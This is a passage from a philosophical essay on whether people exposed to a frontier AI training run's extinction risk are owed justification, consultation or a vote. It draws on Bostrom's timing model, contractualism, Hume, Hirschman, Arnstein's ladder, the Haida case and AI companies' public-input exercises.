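This holds for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom recognises that people may value their next ten years more than ten years a millennium from now, and that few would bet their life on a coin toss to double the years they have left. But with the degree of caution he takes from health economics, the cut-off is still about 93%.

The average doesn't show the conflict between old and young. Suppose a 20-year-old has 60 years left without AI and an 80-year-old has nine. For someone who cares only about living longer, the highest risk worth taking is 1 − (years left without AI ÷ years left with AI if they survive).

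| What success would bring | Highest risk worth taking at 20 | Highest risk worth taking at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| A life expectancy of 1,400 years | 95.7% | 99.4% |
| Twenty extra years | 25% | 69% |
| Two extra weeks | 0.06% | 0.42% |

If success meant 20 extra years, a gamble with a 50% chance of death would be a good bet for the 80-year-old and a terrible one for the 20-year-old. The training run's 0.1% risk lies between the two figures in the last row. If its medicines added only two weeks to each life, the 20-year-old would lose about eight days of life expectancy and the 80-year-old would gain about 11, so they could disagree about the run without either being mistaken.

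They may disagree even more about when to launch. Suppose ten more years of safety research would cut the risk from 10% to 1%, and that 99% of 20-year-olds but only 40% of 80-year-olds would survive the wait. Launching now gives each of them a 90% chance of the long life. Waiting raises the 20-year-old's chance to about 98% and cuts the 80-year-old's to just under 40%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. In most of his models, the best delay is no more than a few years.

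Contractualists who compare these complaints one by one must side with the 80-year-old, who would lose 50 percentage points by waiting, over any number of 20-year-olds, who would each lose eight by not waiting. Parfit attacked this feature of the theory with a case in which we can either give one person 40 more years of life or give that person and a million others five more years each. He thought it clearly false that we should choose the 40 years.

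A contractualist might answer that the two losses differ in kind. An early launch exposes the 20-year-old to a greater risk that the company will kill her, while a delay deprives the 80-year-old of a rescue from old age. James suggests that missing out on a benefit should count as a complaint only in suitable contexts. Scanlon's principle of rescue requires people to help only when the sacrifice is slight or moderate, and an extra 9% risk of death for everyone on earth is a greater sacrifice than that.

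Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom in his model could also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years would then pass his test, because the average comes to 42 years. If nobody knew who would be among the 3%, each person's prospects would improve, so the launch would also seem justified on the ex ante reading. This is the villain's choice with nearly everyone in the weak boxes. It is strong evidence that an act can be monstrous even when it is a good bet for each person.

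Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people's preferences are nothing like the ones in Bostrom's model. He expects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Haggstrom thinks requiring everyone's consent is probably too much to ask, since it would amount to a prohibition, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree. Bostrom says that his analysis supports no particular policy. A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that the paper's focus on people now alive may be only one component of a more plausible view.

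The surgery comparison supports Haggstrom, because a patient can refuse an operation even if the surgeon is right that it is the patient's best chance.

### Justifying a risk and asking about it

Contractualism does not require anyone to ask the surgeon's question. Its test is whether someone *could* reasonably reject a principle, not whether anyone does. Needless cruelty is wrong even if the victim never objects, and by the same reasoning a gamble that nobody could reasonably reject is permissible even if half of humanity objects to it. The company could therefore apply the test without speaking to the woman.

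The result, which people sometimes call hypothetical consent, isn't a kind of consent. A man who takes his neighbour's car without asking to drive a dying child to hospital may be right that no reasonable neighbour would refuse. That gives him a good argument that he didn't need permission, but his neighbour still hasn't given it.

Scanlon's test can also apply to how people make decisions, and when it does, the woman is owed more. In one of his examples, a city has to remove hazardous waste, and some chemicals will escape. Officials can warn residents to stay indoors, or do the work in secret. Suppose the warnings attract a few curious people to the site, so that more people are hurt than if the officials had kept quiet. Contractualists still favour the warnings. Kumar argues that people have reason not to want officials to hide important information because they think the public can't handle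 it. Scanlon adds that people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices.

The woman can reject a principle that lets a company endanger everyone on earth whenever it privately judges that no one could reasonably object, even if this particular run is a good bet for her. Such a principle makes the company the judge of its own case. The company also cannot work out the answer from the odds alone, since a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old may reasonably disagree about them. Publishing its reasons and letting someone else examine them would burden the company much less than secrecy burdens her.

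How much more the woman can demand is less clear. A warning lets a resident stay indoors, but it gives her no way to avoid the risk. If warnings matter because they let people affect what happens to them, she has reason to want something stronger, such as a part in the decision. But others could reasonably reject a principle that gave every person a veto, because it would let the most cautious person decide for everyone, including the 80-year-old who may not live to see a second attempt.

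The philosopher Rainer Forst tries to connect the moral test to actual politics through a "right to justification". Roughly, people are entitled to reasons for the norms meant to bind them, and these must be reasons they could not reject without asking for privileges they would deny to others. In Hohfeld's terms, each person has a claim to an answer.

It is disputable whether the woman has this right. If it belongs only to people whom a norm binds, she has the same difficulty claiming it as under the all-subjected principle, because the company gives her no orders. She could reply that the company also exercises power over her by exposing her to a risk of death she cannot escape. This seems right, since killing someone is hardly a lesser use of power than giving her an instruction.

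A right to reasons still doesn't include a right to decide. A judge owes a convicted man reasons for his sentence but doesn't need his agreement, and the man can appeal if the reasons are bad. The woman's right to justification would entitle her to an explanation and a chance to answer it. She would also need an independent body to judge the explanation, since the company might call any explanation adequate, and this amounts to a right to contest.

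She needs a further argument to justify a vote, and the conflict between old and young may provide one. If the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old both have good reasons and neither can show that the other is unreasonable, more explanation won't produce a decision. An equal vote would settle the matter without ranking either life above the other. But a lottery would do the same without asking either of them. Some contractualists would use a lottery to choose between rescuing one drowning swimmer and rescuing five.

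## Whether being unable to leave strengthens the claim

Whatever a vote or a lottery decided about the training run, neither the 20-year-old nor the 80-year-old could escape the result. That seems to give them a stronger claim to a say than people who could simply leave. The argument goes like this:

- People who can leave at a tolerable cost can protect themselves from a dangerous decision.
- People who cannot leave depend for protection on their influence over the decision.
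- Influence that the decider may ignore does not protect them.
- So people who cannot leave have a stronger claim to influence that counts.

The premises describe only what protects these people, but the conclusion is about what others owe them. The argument therefore has to assume that people have a claim to some protection against grave dangers that others create. The assumption is limited to grave dangers because being unable to escape something doesn't by itself entitle a person to influence over it. For example, a man who hates pop music can't escape it in shops and taxis, but nobody owes him influence over what musicians record.

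The political theorist Mark Warren makes a similar distinction in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024). He counts only effects on people's fundamental interests in developing their abilities and governing their own lives, and he thinks a claim to inclusion grows with the damage to those interests. Someone who can't get a seat at a new film therefore has no claim. On this view, being unable to leave can strengthen a claim that the danger has already created, but it can't create one by itself.

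### Staying and agreeing

The best-known example of someone who cannot leave is the poor peasant in *Of the Original Contract*, by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume used the example to reject the view, held by some writers of his time, that anyone who goes on living in a country has tacitly agreed to obey its ruler. The peasant speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages, so Hume argued that he has no free choice to leave. Hume compared saying that the peasant consents to saying that a man accepts a ship captain's authority by staying on board, even though he was carried there asleep and would drown if he jumped.

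So the woman has not agreed to the training run by remaining on earth. But it doesn't follow that the man on the ship should help steer it, and Hume didn't think he should. Hume called consent "the best and most sacred" foundation of government, then argued that governments hardly ever have it and must rest on something else. The company could make the same argument about risk. Nobody consents to most of the dangers that other people create, so a lack of consent alone cannot make it wrong to create one. The woman's better argument is that she needs protection and cannot provide it herself.

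Hume's peasant also shows that the ability to leave is a matter of degree. Suppose a man would pay $5,000 to be rid of the danger from a chemical plant. If moving house costs $3,000, he can lose at most that much, however dangerous the plant becomes, provided he finds out in time. If moving costs $30,000, he stays and bears the danger, and being free to leave helps him only if the danger becomes more than six times worse. He has a complaint either way, since he should not have to pay to escape a danger somebody else created. But his loss is limited to the cost of moving, while the woman's has no such limit because she cannot leave at any price.

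### Exit and voice

The usual names for these alternatives, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A parent who is unhappy with a school can exit by moving the child elsewhere, or use voice by complaining and organising. Hirschman worried that easy exit would weaken voice. Once the parents who complain have moved their children to private schools, officials may feel little pressure to improve the public ones. On his account, people who cannot leave an organisation could have more influence over it, because it would have to find ways of hearing them.

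Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, pointed out that people who cannot leave may also stay silent. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, go further and conclude that voice has power only when the speaker could leave. In their model, which *Taking Voice Seriously* examines in detail, a government takes something from a citizen, who may leave, protest or put up with it. The government gives it back only if the citizen would rather leave than accept the loss and the government would rather give it back than lose him.

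Their example is Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the country's stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low because the family could have moved its money abroad, so it did not need to complain. By contrast, the woman cannot leave, and the company would lose nothing if she did.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2024) argues in *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* that this pattern is unfair, because people should have power over an agreement in proportion to their legitimate stakes in it. Free bargaining tends to give more power to those with less at stake, because they can more easily walk away. Marx saw this in the bargain between a worker who needs wages to live and an employer who can hire someone else. At an AI company, investors can withdraw their money, engineers can join a rival and customers can cancel their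 subscriptions, so they all have some influence over the training run. The woman has her life at stake but lacks this source of influence, because she has nothing to withdraw.

*Taking Voice Seriously* objects that the model of Clark, Golder and Golder assumes a fixed pie and a government that already knows how its citizens will react. Without those assumptions, people who cannot leave can have considerable influence. In an example from the political scientist Luis Medina, a dictator considers raising water charges fivefold. Everyone needs water and nobody can find it cheaper elsewhere, so a sudden increase might turn scattered grievances into a revolt. A cautious ruler would double the charge, then perhaps triple it, and back down at the first sign of unrest. The least influential people may be those who could leave at some expense, because they neither leave nor organise. This prediction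 is theoretical, and the paper calls for experiments and observational studies of it.

Even if the prediction is right, it offers the woman little comfort. The dictator can learn by going slightly too far and then retreating, because higher water charges hurt every household straight away. A company that imposes a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction cannot learn this way, because the risk hurts nobody until the disaster happens, when it is too late to retreat. Protest before the run might still change the company's mind, so influence can protect people even if the decider may ignore it, but only for as long as the decider chooses to listen. Some philosophers regard living at another's mercy like this as a wrong in itself.

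### Protection without influence

The line about depending on influence has a more serious fault. People who cannot leave need someone with the power to protect them, and their own influence is only one way of getting that. For example, rights that courts and inspectors enforce are a prisoner's main protection against a brutal guard, and a say in running the prison would be a poor substitute.

Christiano describes four ways to help the weaker side of an unequal bargain. One is to give weaker parties more resources, as unemployment insurance allows a worker to refuse a bad job. But no amount of money would let the woman move to another planet. Another is to help weaker parties bargain together through something like a union. But a union is powerful because its members can all stop work, and most people exposed to the run give the company nothing they could withhold. Their governments might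 have more to bargain with, such as access to markets or to computer chips.

The remaining two remedies are to regulate the terms directly, as a minimum wage does, or to replace bargaining with a joint decision, as in workplace democracy. Both could protect her, but regulation could do so without giving her any say. Christiano thinks fairness requires a greater say where the weaker side's disadvantage is greater. We can use that principle to judge how much say an inescapable danger might justify, if a say is the right remedy, but it doesn't rule out regulation.

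In Barry's best-known example, five train passengers, some of them smokers, share a compartment and must decide whether to allow smoking or ban it. A majority vote seems the natural solution because nobody can escape the smoke or the ban, and no passenger has special authority over the others. The vote would matter much less if passengers could move to an empty compartment next door.

But suppose one passenger has such severe asthma that the smoke could kill her. Being unable to leave matters more to her than to anyone else, so by the argument above she has the strongest claim of the five. One vote in five is a very poor way to meet that claim, because the others can outvote her. They should not smoke, even if the majority wants to. When the harm is this serious, the argument supports a prohibition or a veto at least as well as it supports a vote.

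The training run endangers everyone, including the people who want it to go ahead, as if the smokers had asthma too. This shared danger restores some of the equality that made a vote seem fair. Christiano's idea of a common world helps explain why such equality matters. People live in a common world when nearly all their basic interests are bound up together, as they are for the citizens of one country. His chapter argues that people should have equal votes because their stakes are roughly equal across all the decisions they make together. Someone may have little at stake in a vote on schools and a great deal in one on pensions, but over many votes these differences roughly cancel out. If they did not, he would have a case for giving some people's votes more weight.

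Humanity as a whole is at best a partial common world. Most of what happens in a village school in Peru affects no one in Norway. Christiano also warns that an early attempt to centralise world politics would probably produce "very unhappy and tyrannical government". A decision that could kill everyone is unusual because all of everyone's basic interests depend on it. His reasoning might therefore support joint control over that one decision without supporting world government on other matters. It would need some adjustment, though, because people who lose a vote on extinction may have no later vote to win.

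### When the deciders are exposed too

The executives of a chemical company can live upwind of its plant, but an AI company's executives and their children would die with everyone else if a training run killed everyone. This shared risk can make the executives seem trustworthy, just as passengers trust a pilot partly because the pilot would die in the same crash.

Sharing the danger removes the most obvious motive for recklessness, which is that somebody else will suffer for it. But this is true only of extinction, because a catastrophe that killed a third of humanity might spare many of the people who had money, early warning and somewhere remote to go.

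Even if failure would kill everyone, some people may gain more than others from success. The woman gains a month if the run succeeds and loses 40 years if it fails, so the highest risk worth taking for her is about 0.2%. An executive of the same age gains the same month, but also wealth and a place in history. If he values these as much as five extra years of life, his limit is about 11%, more than 50 times hers. He could sincerely say that he would never take a risk he considered too high for his own family, and still accept one far above her limit. The fact that he shares the danger is therefore less reassuring, as it would be with a pilot who earned a fortune for landing an hour early.

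Attitudes to risk can widen the gap. People who found companies in a dangerous and uncertain industry are probably not among the most cautious people. They are also likely to think the danger is small, because people who think it is large have more reason to stay away. Suppose ten companies judge the danger independently, and each has a 10% chance of underestimating it badly enough to go ahead with a run that it would otherwise cancel. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. The people at all ten would die if that company was wrong, but this won't deter it if it believes it is right.

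Competition can keep an executive's fear for his own life from restraining him. If he is certain that a rival will start an equally dangerous run whatever he does, holding back will not save him. If he thinks the rival is less careful, he may conclude that going first is safer. Two companies can each believe the other is less careful, although at least one must be mistaken.

The risk also adds up across companies. Suppose five companies each start a run with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, and the new medicines bring the same benefit however many runs succeed. The total risk is about 0.5%. The woman can expect to gain 30 days of life and lose 73, so the five runs together leave her worse off, even though a single run would have been worth the risk. Each executive's own run shortens his life expectancy by only about two weeks, and he values the rewards as much as five years of life.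 If he alone withdraws, he gives up those rewards and still faces a 0.4% risk from the other four runs.

This shows that the executives may accept far more danger than the woman would, even though their lives depend on the same result. It doesn't prove that they will choose badly. Sharing the danger also doesn't give them authority over her. The captain of Hume's ship would drown too if it sank, but that gives him no better claim to the sleeping man's consent.

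### From one town to the whole world

The argument from being unable to leave is stronger at some scales than at others. The table compares the chemical plant, a government's nuclear power programme and the training run.

| | Chemical plant | National nuclear programme | Frontier AI training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where exposed people can go | Another town | Another country, if it admits them | Nowhere |
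| What the deciders lose if they go | Perhaps workers and local goodwill | Taxpayers and skilled workers | Nothing, since nobody can go |
| Whether the deciders share the danger | Often not | Some of them do | Yes, if it would kill everyone |
| Who else can protect exposed people | Local and national authorities | Courts and elected representatives, for citizens | Mainly the few governments that could stop the company |

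When a risk is confined to one town, a government can often give residents a way to leave. Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, argues that democrats have neglected exit as a source of power that is effective and takes little effort to use, particularly for people without a voice. He has in mind measures such as school vouchers, which give poorer parents a choice that richer ones already have. A grant for moving house would do something similar for the plant's neighbours. It would be a poor solution for someone whose family and work are in the town, but it would make them less dependent on the plant's managers.

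Vallier (2018) argues in *Exit, Voice, and Public Reason* that citizens can sometimes influence a state more effectively by leaving a legal order they cannot accept than by deliberating, and he suggests federalism as a way to make leaving easier. Leaving a country lets a citizen escape a bad law, but it may not let her escape radioactive fallout, which can cross borders. States can also forbid people to leave. Hume mentions that the emperor Tiberius treated a Roman knight's attempt to flee to the Parthians as a crime, and that the old rulers of Muscovy forbade travel on pain of death. Even a citizen who is free to leave needs another country to admit her.

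Nobody could escape the danger of the training run by moving abroad, even with a grant and open borders. The company's fellow citizens are as trapped as the woman is, but unlike her, they can vote out a government that permits the run. If that government stops the run to save its own citizens, it will save her too, because no one can make the run safe for one country alone. But she can't rely on this, because the government will weigh the danger against the jobs, tax revenue and military power that the run would bring to its own country. Like the executive, it shares her danger but expects a larger reward, and she has no vote to make it take her life into account.

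## Being heard: consultation and influence

The company, or the government that could stop it, might at least ask the woman what she thinks of the training run. Consultation is the easiest way to give people a say because the decider still makes the decision. Outsiders can check whether a company published a document and held a hearing, but they can't easily check whether it gave any weight to what people said. The political philosopher David Miller thinks consultation is usually enough for people who live outside a country but are affected by its decisions, which is plausible only if being consulted gives them some influence.

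### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known attack on consultation comes from American city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, took her examples from three federal programmes of the 1960s. Urban renewal cleared and rebuilt run-down districts, the anti-poverty programme paid for local Community Action Agencies, and Model Cities gave cities grants to plan the recovery of poor neighbourhoods. She arranged what officials called participation on eight rungs, from the least power for citizens to the most:

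1. Manipulation: officials put residents on advisory committees to win their support. Arnstein describes a neighbourhood council that endorses a new $2 million-a-year service centre, then finds that it only refers people to the same queues at the same agencies.
2. Therapy: officials treat powerless people as if they were ill. A baby in Pennsylvania died after a hospital doctor sent it home with instructions to feed it sugar water. The local anti-poverty board invited the father to child-care classes instead of investigating the hospital.
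3. Informing: officials explain and residents listen. In Providence, Rhode Island, officials planned six playgrounds for a neighbourhood that was half black and half white, and put four of them in the white district. After a long technical answer about land costs, the residents' representatives endorsed the plan.
4. Consultation: officials ask for opinions through surveys, meetings and hearings, without promising to act on them.
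5. Placation: a few hand-picked residents join a board on which other people hold the majority, or a committee whose advice officials may reject.
6. Partnership: residents and officials share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone. In Philadelphia, residents won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, and the city's planners could not send a plan to the council until they had settled any differences with the residents' organisation.
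7. Delegated power: residents have the upper hand. A neighbourhood corporation in New Haven, Connecticut, held 11 of 21 seats on the board and received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant.
8. Citizen control: residents run a programme themselves, with no intermediary between them and the source of the money. A farmers' cooperative in Alabama had an elected board of two poor black farmers from each of ten counties.

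Arnstein calls the bottom two rungs of her ladder of participation nonparticipation, the middle three tokenism and the top three citizen power. She considers consultation by itself tokenism because it "offers no assurance that citizen concerns and ideas will be taken into account." It can still work, as her Denver example shows. Planners there assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed lessons in how to shop. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and the planners, though not obliged to listen, agreed to set up credit institutions instead. At a meeting in New Haven, the organisers asked 300 residents to raise their hands for or against a health clinic, and told them that this was participation in planning.

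The people who choose the questions in a consultation can strongly influence the answers. Repeated surveys found that poor mothers most wanted playgrounds, but most of the mothers did not know what else they could ask for. Arnstein suspects that they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. Similarly, a company that asks the public how its chatbot should talk about politics will not learn whether the public wants the training run to happen at all.

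Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents. In all but one of these, the residents had forced the city to negotiate, partly by threatening to oppose its application for a federal grant. That threat gave them bargaining power, which the woman lacks because the company needs nothing from her. She would gain some if a government refused to license the run until the company had answered people's objections.

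Arnstein's ladder has no rung for compensation or for the right to contest decisions. One of her own examples shows that this is a serious omission. After years of neglect, Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York district of 450,000 people, needed a lawsuit to get its first member of Congress in 1968.

### Objections to the ladder

Arnstein meant the ladder to be provocative and acknowledged that it was a simplification. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single group with a single opinion. Later critics have objected to the idea of a ladder itself.

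Jonathan Tritter and Alison McCallum (2006), in *The Snakes and Ladders of User Involvement*, apply Arnstein's ladder of participation to health care. They argue that patients may want different kinds of involvement at different times, and that some want none, so we cannot assume that people on a lower rung have lost something. Kevin Collins and Ray Ison (2006), in *Dare We Jump off Arnstein's Ladder?*, object that the ladder measures only power over a decision. People who disagree about what the problem is, as they often do in managing a river, may first need to learn from one another.

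Archon Fung's *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006) replaces the single ladder of participation with three dimensions: who takes part, how they communicate and reach decisions, and how much authority they have over the outcome. A public meeting and a panel chosen by lot may have the same authority but draw very different people. Fung also argues that more power for participants is not always better, because in some cases the public should only advise.

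These are good objections to using the ladder as a scale of merit. A binding vote by 300 badly informed people could easily be worse than advice from 300 well-informed ones. The real risks of frontier AI are also much more disputed than the stipulated 1 in 1,000, so Collins and Ison's point about learning applies to them with some force. But Arnstein's complaint about consultation still holds despite all three criticisms. Unlike a patient who prefers to leave a decision to her doctor, the woman has not chosen a lower rung. However much she and the company learn from each other, she still needs to know whether the company must do anything differently as a result.

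### Feeling heard

People often value a hearing even when it can't change anything. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, tested this with 179 undergraduates. One group could give their opinions before the experimenter set a goal for their task, a second only afterwards, and a third not at all. Within each group, students received relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none, with about 20 students in each of the nine combinations.

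The students who spoke before the experimenter set the goal rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterward, too late to affect the goal, still rated the procedure fairer than those who never spoke did. Feeling in control explained only part of the benefit of speaking. Relevant information also made the procedure seem fairer.

The task was minor, and nobody's life depended on the goal. Still, the second group is strong evidence that people can find a procedure fairer even when they have no influence over its result. In two studies published in 2003, researchers had people appraise their own written assignments and promised them different amounts of influence over the final evaluation. People's sense of the process's fairness depended on how much they appreciated having their say, not on how much effect they thought it had.

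People who are consulted and then ignored can also feel worse than if they had never been asked. The psychologist Robert Folger called this a frustration effect in the 1970s. In *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting*, Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel (2012) found a similar effect in workplaces. Employees who thought their managers did not intend to consider their opinions spoke up less, and this was associated with more conflict among colleagues.

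*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2026) reports an online survey experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. A minipublic is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study an issue and make recommendations. Compared with the usual decision by elected representatives, a minipublic tended to raise political support if the government fully adopted its recommendations and to lower it if the government did not adopt them. The students in the 1990 experiment learned that they had spoken too late, but nobody asked them for a recommendation and then turned it down. The two sets of results are therefore consistent if it is visible refusal that angers people.

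Satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether a consultation had influence. Suppose 80% of people call a hearing fair when it could change the decision, and 60% when it could not. If both kinds of hearing were equally likely beforehand, one person's favourable rating raises the chance that the hearing could change the decision from 50% to only 57%. A survey of thousands would help more, but only if we already knew both percentages. A company could also score well by asking only about things it was happy to change. Even adopting a recommendation is weak evidence of influence if the company had already planned to do the same thing.

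### Legal duties to consult

Courts can't measure sincerity either, but they can require steps that make a sham consultation harder. The Haida people have claimed title to Haida Gwaii, a group of islands off the west coast of Canada, for more than 100 years. They made their canoes, clothing and totem poles from the islands' cedar. British Columbia licensed a forestry company to log almost a quarter of the islands' land. It renewed the licence three times and approved its transfer to another company, Weyerhaeuser, without the Haida's consent. The Haida had a strong claim, but proving it would take years, and by then much of the old forest might be gone.

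In *Haida Nation v British Columbia*, the Supreme Court of Canada (2004) held that a government that knows of a credible claim to a right must consult the claimants before doing something that might harm that right, even if the right has not been proven. The province had argued that it had no such duty until the right was proven. How much the government must do depends on the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the harm. If the claim is weak or the harm minor, it may be enough to give notice, disclose information and discuss any issues raised. If the claim is strong and money could not make up for the damage, the claimants may be entitled to make submissions, take a formal part in the decision-making and receive written reasons that show how their concerns affected the result.

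The province may also have to change its plans to avoid irreparable harm. It does not have to reach an agreement, and the Haida have no veto while their claim is unproven. The Court accepted, however, that some established indigenous rights may require consent. A court can review whether the government consulted reasonably, but it focuses on the process rather than the outcome.

British Columbia argued that it had consulted the Haida before issuing permits to cut particular trees. The Supreme Court of Canada held that this was too late, because planning under the main licence had largely determined how much timber the company could cut, and discussing individual permits had little effect on the total. Similarly, an AI company consults the public too late if it decides in private to train a more dangerous model and then asks only about the model's tone.

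By the Court's two measures, the woman would be entitled to the fullest consultation, since nobody disputes her claim to her own life and no payment could make up for human extinction. But she can't claim the Haida's right, which comes from what Canadian law calls the honour of the Crown, a duty to deal fairly with peoples who were there before the Europeans and were never conquered. She has no such history with the company's government. The Supreme Court of Canada also held that Weyerhaeuser owed the Haida no duty to consult, because only the government had that duty.

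International law has rules for dangers that cross borders, although governments wrote them with factories and power stations in mind. The Espoo Convention, which European countries, Canada and the United States signed in 1991, covers projects likely to do significant environmental harm in another country. The host government must notify the other country and give the public there an opportunity to comment equivalent to its own public's. It must take due account of their comments and send the other country its final decision with reasons. That would answer part of the woman's complaint, because her objection would count in the same way as a neighbour's. But the Convention's list of projects includes nuclear reactors and oil refineries, not training runs. The United States never ratified it, and China is not a party.

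In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted articles on preventing harm across borders. These suit the training run better in one respect, because their definition of risk expressly includes a low probability of disastrous harm. Under the articles, a government should assess such an activity before authorising it, notify the countries at risk and wait up to six months for their reply. It should then consult them to seek a fair balance of interests. If they can't agree, it may still authorise the activity but must take the other countries' interests into account. It should also inform the people who might be harmed and find out what they think.

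The Commission's articles never became a treaty, and they cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". An explosion at a chemical plant qualifies, but lawyers could argue for years about whether a model that helps someone make a virus does. Under both the articles and the Convention, governments negotiate with each other, so the woman would depend on her own government to press her case. It might prefer to drop her objection in exchange for access to the model.

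### Public input on AI

AI companies have already held their own consultations. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) offer a scale for judging them in *Democratic AI is Possible*. Their Democracy Levels run from L0 to L5, according to how much power over a decision an organisation has handed to a democratic process. They based the scale partly on the levels used for self-driving cars, which also describe a gradual handover of control. The table applies the levels to the training run and roughly matches them to Arnstein's rungs.

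| Level | What the company must do | How this would apply to the training run | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company decides alone | Manipulation to informing |
| L1 | Interpret the public's advice as it sees fit | A panel advises against the run, and the company may start it anyway | Consultation or placation |
| L2 | Follow the decision unless it amends or vetoes it by rules fixed in advance | The run stops unless the company uses its veto under those rules | Between placation and partnership |
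| L3 | Follow the decision if it is feasible | The run stops | Delegated power |
| L4 | Hold a binding process whenever a set condition is met | Any run above a certain size goes to a panel automatically | Delegated power |
| L5 | Hand over control of the process too | Democratic bodies decide which runs need a panel and how it works | Citizen control |

One company can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up the levels too quickly. If participants are badly informed, unrepresentative or easy to manipulate, a higher level only commits the company to a bad decision. Fung's objection that more power is not always better therefore applies less to this framework than to the ladder.

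Anthropic's 2023 exercise with members of the American public was at L1. Participants proposed principles for how an AI should behave and voted on one another's proposals. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic removed duplicates, slightly altered the principles and trained a research model on them, and later used one clause to train a released model. So the public had some influence on a real product, but Anthropic chose the question and did not ask whether it should build a more powerful AI.

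OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with ways of collecting public input. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their answers with its rulebook and adopted some of the changes they suggested. This was also L1, because OpenAI decided which disagreements mattered.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI had stronger legal consequences. It sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, including the duty to manage catastrophic risks. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others could comment on successive drafts before its publication in July 2025. This was still consultation, because the experts decided the wording. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet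 their obligations under the Act either way. A comment that changed the code could therefore change what a company has to do, which no comment to Anthropic or OpenAI could guarantee. However, the code covers how to manage dangerous models, and the commenters had no power to forbid one.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposes a citizens' assembly on how fast frontier AI should be developed. The assembly would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Its argument starts from the fact that several heads of AI companies said in September 2026 that development should slow down, but none of them can safely do so alone. The United States and China have the same problem with each other.

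Landemore compares this to a stag hunt, a problem that game theorists take from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each is tempted to leave for a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag and would leave only for fear that the others will leave first, so they need assurance that the others will stay. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators into their companies, but evaluators who work for a company and use its own definition of danger will do little to reassure its rivals. Landemore therefore also wants a witness whom every side can believe.

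One argument for consultation is that an assembly might have influence without legal power. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two developers, racing is worth 4 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Each should slow down if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to do so. If an assembly's public verdict raised each developer's estimate of that likelihood from 30% to 50%, the verdict could stop the race.

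But if racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down is worth 12, each developer does better by racing even when it is certain the other will keep its word. That is a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance does not solve it. Landemore denies that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, since a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Developers that expect a decisive lead and think the danger is small may disagree, and they are the ones that most need restraining.

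An assembly would also add less to the woman's own power than its small size suggests. If 1,000 members are chosen by lot from 8 billion people to take a binding majority vote, her chance of being a member is 1 in 8 million. If the forecast for the assembly's vote is 50% with an error of 5 points, as it was for the worldwide vote, each member has about a 1 in 125 chance of deciding the result. Her overall chance of being decisive is then about 1 in 1 billion, the same as in the worldwide vote. The size of the assembly makes almost no difference, because a smaller one gives her a lower chance of being chosen but more power if she is. The better argument for an assembly is that 1,000 people can spend weeks questioning experts, which would be impossible for 8 billion.

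### Giving consultation some influence

A consultation has influence if what people say could change the decision. The company would therefore have to consult them before committing to the run, and not going ahead would have to be an option. A smaller run, a delay or stricter safeguards should also be options, since a company is more likely to change its plan than to abandon it.

People would also need help they can trust. The woman cannot check a claim that the risk is 1 in 1,000, and she has little reason to take the company's word for it. The residents' organisation in Philadelphia received more than $20,000 a month in public funds, which paid for its own planners and other staff. A worldwide consultation would need similar support, including independent specialists who could inspect the company's evidence. Companies would object that this exposes their secrets. The specialists could keep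 technical details confidential and publish their conclusions, but the public would then have to trust the specialists instead of the company.

The company could show whether it had listened by giving an outside body a sealed record of its provisional decision before the consultation began, along with the findings or arguments that would change its mind. The body could later compare this record with the final decision and the company's written reasons. This would be better evidence of influence than a survey of how people felt, although a company could cheat by recording a worse plan than the one it already intended to follow.

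None of these steps guarantees that the company will act on a good objection. Changing the default would do more. At L2, a recommendation to delay the run would take effect unless the company overrode it on grounds fixed in advance. Someone other than the company would have to judge whether those grounds applied. Otherwise, the company could override every recommendation and call its own reasons sufficient.

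A time limit would meet the objection, which the company might raise, that a consultation with no end would amount to a veto. The International Law Commission's articles set a limit of six months. That is a long time for a company racing its competitors, but it is far less than the forty years the woman stands to lose.

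## Voting: equal and weighted votes for the affected

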